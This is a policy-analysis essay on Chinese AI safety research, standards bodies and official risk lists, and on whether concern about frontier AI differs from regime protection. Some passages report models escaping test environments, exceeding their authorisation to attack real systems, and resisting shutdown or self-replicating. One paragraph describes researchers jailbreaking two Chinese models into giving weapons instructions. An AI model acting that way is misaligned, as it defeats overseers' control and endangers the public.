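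The subject of the papers also changed. In 2024 Concordia AI saw more attention to power-seeking and to chemical and biological misuse, whereas earlier tests had dealt with toxic language, bias and forbidden content. But Concordia's categories extend well beyond catastrophic risks and include watermarking and deepfake detection, which a censor would also find useful. One notable paper in the 2024 edition describes a Shanghai AI Lab benchmark that tests models for Chinese values, such as harmony, as well as for ordinary harmlessness.

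Concordia AI chose these categories, drawing on the work of Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco. The counts therefore show how much Chinese research fits a definition that comes largely from abroad. Concordia AI also promotes AI safety, so it has an interest in showing that the field is growing. But it regularly publishes findings that don't help its cause. It reported in 2024 that AI safety projects set up by influential industry associations dealt mainly with content and data security. In *AI Safety in China #21*, it said that China's first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms.

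Even a perfect count of this research would be weak evidence of state priorities. Academics have some freedom to choose their subjects, and they may choose one because it is fashionable or easy to publish. The Chinese government funds much of the country's university research, so it at least permits this work, but that doesn't make it a priority. EconoTimes quotes Nick Corvino, who wrote an essay in ChinaTalk, as saying that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money".

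### Advisers, an association and a standards group

The scientists can reach officials more directly than by publishing papers. Chinese academics often serve as a channel for policy ideas and advise senior Party leaders, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025).

In February 2025 several of these advisers launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) alongside the AI summit in Paris. They described it as China's version of the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of existing bodies, including Tsinghua, BAAI, Shanghai AI Lab and the industry ministry's think tank, CAICT. Its phone number and address are at Tsinghua. Unlike the British and American institutes, it does not test models itself. Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claim of government support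 credible, but say its exact relationship with the government is unclear. Its Chinese name (中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络) puts development before safety, the reverse of the English order.

Singer and colleagues thought a speech by Xi might show CnAISDA's influence on China's leaders, and they proposed the World AI Conference in July 2025 as an early test. The result was mixed. CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned that people could misuse AI to make weapons of mass destruction. The conference also released an action plan with detailed safety proposals, but Concordia AI found it unclear how anyone would carry them out. In *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, published that October, Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025) still saw obstacles to turning CnAISDA's ambition into influence.

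Drafting standards attracts less attention but probably matters more, because regulators can use standards to judge companies. TC260 has a working group on AI safety, and *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) lists its leaders. The chair is Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Lab, who attended the Shanghai dialogue but is not listed as a signer. One vice-chair, Wei Kai, heads CAICT's AI institute and did sign. Another vice-chair comes from a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so people who worry about catastrophe are writing standards with people who work for the police. At the group's first meeting, Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance". A few days later, TC260 published priorities that included agent safety and guardrails, along with data security and chatbots that imitate people.

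Wei's case also shows that an individual's signature does little to commit his institution. In July 2025 he signed the statement that some AI systems already tend to undermine human control. Four months later, CAICT rated loss of control over artificial general intelligence a medium-low priority.

### The red lines and the first framework

The scientists' influence may be clearest in the first edition of TC260's framework. Its warnings about AI that copies itself and seeks power, and about AI that helps people make weapons of mass destruction, closely match the red lines on replication, power seeking and weapons. Influence is plausible because the framework came out six months after the Beijing meeting, the signers had presented their list to officials, and TC260 drafts its texts with outside experts.

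But TC260's scenario does not match the red lines exactly. It adds AI becoming self-aware and leaves out the red line on AI deceiving its designers. TC260 could have found both "self-awareness" and "power-seeking" elsewhere, since a Tianjin University benchmark was already testing models for them by May 2024.

China's leaders were also talking about red lines before the scientists met. *The State of AI Safety in China* reports that Premier Li Qiang, answering a question at Davos in January 2024, discussed red lines that AI must not cross if humanity is to avoid existential risks. Advisers such as Xue may have given him the idea, or he and the scientists may both have taken it from the international discussion around Britain's AI Safety Summit, which China had attended two months earlier. It seems more likely than not that the scientists had some influence on the framework, but establishing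 this would require drafting records or an account from one of the drafters.

### Useful abroad

A sceptic could still argue that Beijing tolerates these scientists because they are useful abroad. They give China a voice in international talks on AI safety and make it look responsible, while placing almost no burden on its developers. Singer and colleagues partly agree. They think the experts are genuinely concerned about catastrophe, but that the government backs CnAISDA mainly to take part in global governance. This would explain why the association debuted in Paris and does no testing at home.

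Concordia AI's foreign work could serve the same purpose. Maxwell (2026), in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks of Advanced AI*, reports that a delegation briefed OpenAI staff in San Francisco in October 2026. Its discussions in the United States covered a possible coordinated international slowdown of the most powerful systems. A month earlier, China's foreign ministry had dismissed a similar idea as fearmongering. Whether or not officials encourage such trips, Beijing can learn from them what Americans might offer without changing its public position.

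Usefulness abroad doesn't explain everything. The standards group writes mainly for Chinese companies, and its work brings China little credit overseas. The scientists also address readers at home. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) carried the London warning in Chinese, though only on a university news page. A government can also value these people for diplomatic reasons and still believe some of what they tell it.

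The proposals the state has adopted are a better test of the scientists' standing. TC260 now uses much of their vocabulary, but their more demanding proposals are not binding in China: registration based on computing power or capability, proof of safety from developers, an international audit, and a third of research budgets for safety. Companies do have to file chatbots with the CAC, but that requirement is based on public use rather than capability. The Singaporean broadcaster CNA reported in September 2026 that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. That would explain why they have accepted the scientists' list of dangers but not the measures the scientists think those dangers require.

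## Whether concern about frontier AI is separate from protecting the regime

Some people think Beijing fears runaway AI only because it fears losing power, and they make three claims. First, Chinese doctrine ranks political security above everything else. Second, the binding rules for Chinese companies control speech, while frontier risk appears mostly in voluntary texts. Third, when officials warn of "loss of control", they may be worried about the Party losing control. Each claim is partly true, but even together they don't show that the concern about frontier AI is just concern for the regime.

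### The security minister's list

The best recent support for the claim about ranking comes from Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, who runs China's intelligence service and secret police. On 13 September 2026 he published an essay, *Comprehensively Build a Strong Security Barrier for Artificial Intelligence*, in the CAC's own journal, a day before TC260 released the third edition of its framework. He invoked the holistic approach to national security. Chen then listed six risks, in this order:

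1. Political security: "hostile forces" use deepfakes, generated text and fake accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict, which threatens China's political system and ideology.
2. Cyberattacks: new models find software flaws and chain attacks together automatically, so attackers need less skill and money to threaten China's critical infrastructure.
3. Espionage and leaks: foreign spies gather data with AI, and Chinese users put sensitive information into foreign AI products.
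4. Technological monopoly: some countries restrict access to advanced technology in the name of national security.
5. Social governance: opaque algorithms may worsen bias, it is unclear who is responsible for automated decisions, and the law lags behind the technology.
6. Warfare: AI is moving from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

None of the six items on Chen's list is an AI system escaping human control. Most of the harm comes from enemies, careless users or foreign governments. The fifth item, which includes opaque algorithms, comes closest to describing a fault in the AI itself. The list doesn't support Concordia AI's reading of an earlier essay by Chen as a sign of concern about loss of control.

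Chen's list does cover part of the other half of frontier risk, catastrophic misuse, since it puts cyberattacks second. Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026) notes that Chen named two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, but did not allege that anyone had used them against China. He was worried about what the models make possible, and many AI safety researchers think about misuse the same way. Foreign coverage paid more attention to his first item, the threat to political stability, which Business Standard put in its headline, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026).

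A CAC official had given a very different list twelve days earlier. 界面's *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (2026) reports that Wang Lihong, a deputy head of the CAC's cybersecurity coordination bureau, described five risks from AI. The first was built-in technical weaknesses. The second was a leap in what models can do. Wang cited recent incidents in which models under evaluation had broken out of their test environments and attacked real systems, and said that "extreme loss of control" called for a high degree of vigilance. The third was agents that attackers could hijack. Illegal and harmful content came only fourth, grouped with easier access to risky biology and job losses. The fifth was foreign "technological hegemony".

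The order of Wang's list probably reflects the bureau's work on network security, just as Chen's reflects the job of a spy chief. That makes the absence of speech from nearer the top weaker evidence that the CAC, China's main internet censor, cares about AI for reasons other than speech.

The two lists more likely reflect one system that has both concerns and ranks them than two institutions with separate concerns. Both bodies answer to the Party, the CAC's journal published Chen's essay, and Party doctrine clearly puts political security first if the two concerns conflict. But concern about frontier AI can rank lower and still be separate from concern about political security. Officials also rank food safety below political security, and presumably they would want food to be safe even if unsafe food never caused a protest.

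### What regulators enforce

The claim about enforcement is stronger. The Interim Measures on generative AI services, which have been binding since August 2023, require AI output to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system. Providers of services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and file with the regulator. The Measures do not apply to developers who offer no service to the public in China, so they do not cover a company that trains a dangerous model and keeps it in the laboratory, although some of the most worrying behaviour so far has appeared during testing.

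The 2025 national standard, which lists 31 risks, is formally voluntary but gets much of its force from the filing system. China Media Project notes that related standards released with it also cover filtering training data and labelling training examples. So content control affects how Chinese companies build their models as well as what they test at the end.

The May 2026 guidelines on AI agents have less legal force. They appear to be the "Implementation Opinions" on agents that People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, described in September. The newspaper classed the 2023 Measures as departmental rules, a type of binding law, but cited the Opinions as part of a predictable "policy environment" for industry. Under China's Administrative Penalty Law, official documents that rank below laws, regulations and rules cannot create penalties. If an agent escapes its operator's control, the regulator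 would therefore have to find a breach of another law before it could fine the developer. The guidelines still have more authority than TC260's framework, since ministries and regulators issued them.

Critics who compare only AI rules overlook some binding laws. China's criminal code punishes attacks on computer systems, and its Biosecurity Law bans making biological weapons, whether or not the offender used AI. The legislature has also added AI to the Cybersecurity Law, as Xinhua noted in a commentary on Xi's July speech. But laws against hacking and weapons apply mainly to the people who do the harm. They don't require developers to check before release whether a model could help those people, or whether it would resist being shut down.

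There is also an innocent explanation for the order in which the rules arrived. Chatbots that could produce forbidden speech were already on the market in 2023, while agents that could break into real systems came later. Officials and state-linked experts are now asking for broader controls:

- China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Chen wants stronger security reviews, a platform to monitor risks and give early warning, and specific laws that would cover research and development as well as use. Such laws could close the gap for unreleased models.
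- Hu Naying, who helps run safety governance at CAICT's AI institute, called for independent testing of highly autonomous models before release, and again after major updates or when a model gets new tools or wider permissions. Her article, 新华每日电讯's *AI越界警示* (2026), also urges developers and regulators not to let safety requirements "stay on paper".
- Zhang Hongshi, the head of the Guangxi Academy of Social Sciences, wrote in People's Daily on 1 December that high-risk uses of AI should face testing, continuous monitoring and legal controls on market entry. He listed systems getting out of control among the risks.

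These are still only proposals, and Zhang in particular has little say in national policy. The enforcement claim is therefore true for now, but that may change if the government turns some of the proposals into law.

The research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 Chinese model releases, or less than 4%. This is weaker support for the critics than it first seems, because it measures companies more than the state. A developer may run tests and keep the results private, or file them confidentially with the regulator. A count of releases can also give a minor variant the same weight as a flagship model. The figure suggests that the government has not made publication a condition of release, but it can't show what officials fear.

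### Four test cases

The third claim, about whose control is at stake, is hard to settle from slogans. Concrete cases are more useful because readers can ask whether a government that cared only about its own power would object to each one, and whether a government that cared only about preventing mass harm would.

A chatbot that criticises the Party is the clearest case of content control. It is doing what its user asked and puts nobody in physical danger, yet Chinese rules are strictest here. When China Media Project asked three Chinese chatbots for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, DeepSeek's and Zhipu's named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives. A regulator interested only in frontier risk would ignore such questions. A Chinese official might still call a chatbot that criticised the Party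 "uncontrollable", and to that extent the critics are right that the word can cover political content.

A model that copies itself but says nothing political breaks no speech rule, and if it is still in the laboratory, the 2023 Measures don't apply to it at all. TC260 nonetheless warns of self-replication and resistance to shutdown, without connecting either to politics. A government that cared only about its own power would have little reason to worry about such a model until the copies reached systems it depended on.

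Hu's article is even better evidence, because it proposes remedies. She writes that CAICT repeated some of the reported tests and found that, under particular conditions, some frontier models exceeded their authorisation and attacked real systems. She does not think this proves that AI is generally out of control or that it is conscious. She recommends isolating networks, giving agents as few permissions as possible, requiring human confirmation for sensitive operations and making sure operators can stop a task and revoke access. She argues that a written instruction not to go online is no substitute for cutting the connection. She also wants alignment to move from limiting what models say to limiting what they do. Almost none of this would help a censor, and it would be strange for an expert at a government think tank to spend her time on it if officials cared only about speech.

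Some official accounts treat AI itself as the source of danger, but the September article in People's Daily said that AI has no consciousness of its own and that the risk depends on who uses it, how, and for what purpose. It then compared AI without reins to a wild horse that humans can no longer ride. The writer may have meant misuse or a system that no one can control, and may not have distinguished between the two.

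When the threat is an AI agent that attacks a power grid, protecting the Party and protecting people mostly require the same thing. A long blackout would endanger hospital patients and make the government look incompetent. Chinese law already forbids such attacks, and Chen's second risk covers them, but his concern is with *China's* infrastructure. Martin writes that Chen did not discuss China's own offensive hacking, and that leaked documents appear to show a state-backed Chinese platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure. If the documents are genuine, Beijing objects to losing its own grid more than to attacks on grids in general. This is an ordinary national security concern, wider than protecting the Party but much narrower than protecting humanity, and other governments think in similar ways.

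Responsibility is less settled if the agent attacks on its own initiative. Hu calls for clear responsibility for high-risk training and testing, which suggests that current rules don't make clear enough who is responsible for the damage.

An AI model that helps someone engineer a pathogen could cause an epidemic that kills people whatever their politics, and Chinese leaders know from Covid-19 that an epidemic can also threaten the government. Preventing such help therefore serves both public safety and the regime, but it requires different safeguards from political censorship. A model trained to avoid every question about Taiwan may still explain how to grow a dangerous microbe.

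In late 2025, China Media Project researchers using English prompts easily talked DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max into giving instructions for weapons and illegal drugs, including a biological agent. They used a trick that OpenAI had blocked long before. According to DeepSeek's own technical papers, users could get round its model's safeguards up to three times as often as those of comparable models. China Media Project's tests were informal, the models are now old, and the companies may have fixed the weakness since. Still, the results show that the strictest content rules in the world did not make these models safe against this kind of misuse.

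Officials also differ in how they describe the danger of biological weapons. TC260 writes about it plainly. Wang, at the CAC, said only that AI makes it easier to enter sensitive fields such as biology and genetics, and treated this as a problem of research ethics. Chen did not include the danger among his six risks.

In the first, second and fourth cases, a regulator could deal with one concern and neglect the other. The two are therefore separate, even though one government holds both and enforces the first far more strictly.

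### The critics and the defenders

Colville, who wrote both China Media Project articles, would not accept that conclusion so easily. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies made safety commitments that Singer took as evidence of a "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on safeguards against catastrophe. One of Colville's objections is that ten of the 17 also contributed to the 2025 standards, which put core socialist values first. He concludes that the standards probably show what the companies mean by "safety" in their commitments.

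The overlap is real, but it proves less than he suggests. Large Chinese AI companies have to work with the CAC whatever they believe, and a company can test for political speech because the regulator requires it and for cyber misuse because its engineers are worried. Singer's evidence is similarly weak, because a voluntary promise shows what companies were willing to sign, not what they do.

Colville also argues that helping authoritarian governments manipulate information is one of the catastrophic risks of AI. On this view, Chinese content control is part of the danger, and a regulator who enforces it cannot be making AI safe. Anyone thinking of adopting Chinese standards should take this objection to China's idea of safety seriously. But it doesn't show whether Beijing also worries about self-copying models, because a government can create one risk while sincerely trying to prevent another.

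Sheehan argues that Chinese policy documents have gradually widened the term "AI safety" to take in international concerns. Events since 2025 mostly support his argument. TC260 has added detail with each edition of its framework, and a CAC official has warned publicly of extreme loss of control. Sheehan and Singer better explain how official thinking is changing, while Colville better explains what a company must do today to launch a chatbot. More documents alone probably won't persuade the critics, but a rule that stopped a company from releasing a model because it failed a loss-of-control or bioweapons test would be much harder for them to dismiss.

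### Diplomacy and rivalry

A third reading is that talk of frontier risk mainly helps China compete with the United States, and has little to do with either preventing catastrophe or keeping the Party in power. There is good evidence for part of this reading. According to an official expert commentary quoted by China Media Project, TC260's 2025 framework would help "gain international trust" and lay a foundation for Chinese AI to expand abroad. A government that wants to sell AI worldwide has an interest in appearing careful.

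Officials also use safety language to criticize American policy. In his July speech, according to Xinhua, Xi opposed stretching the idea of national security in AI and putting one's own security above that of others. This was almost certainly aimed at export controls, though China's own doctrine also defines security very broadly. Chen and Wang both listed foreign technological dominance as a separate risk. In People's Daily, Zhang supported international work on testing and emergency response only if it safeguards China's national security and development interests. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, noted this combination of safety warnings and opposition to American policy in the week of Chen's essay.

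The view that Chinese concern about frontier AI is meant to impress foreigners explains speeches at international conferences better than work aimed at a Chinese audience. Hu wrote about permissions and network isolation in Chinese for a domestic newspaper, and Wang was speaking at a press conference for China's annual cybersecurity week.

Rivalry's larger effect may be to stop Beijing from acting on foreign test results. Wang accused unnamed countries of fabricating test reports to smear other countries' models. Some foreign reports may be unfair, but regulators who assume that bad results are propaganda could miss real warnings about Chinese systems. Protecting people requires investigating such reports, even when doing so could hurt the country's reputation.

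Open models, which anyone can download and modify, pose risks to both frontier safety and content control, because nobody can reliably stop users from removing a model's safeguards against misuse or its political censorship. A government that put either goal above everything else would hesitate to encourage such models. Yet China Media Project points out that open source has been a key national strategy since 2021, and that Xi has promised to deepen open-source cooperation with other countries. Beijing seems willing to accept some of both risks, at least abroad, in return for faster development and wider use of Chinese AI.
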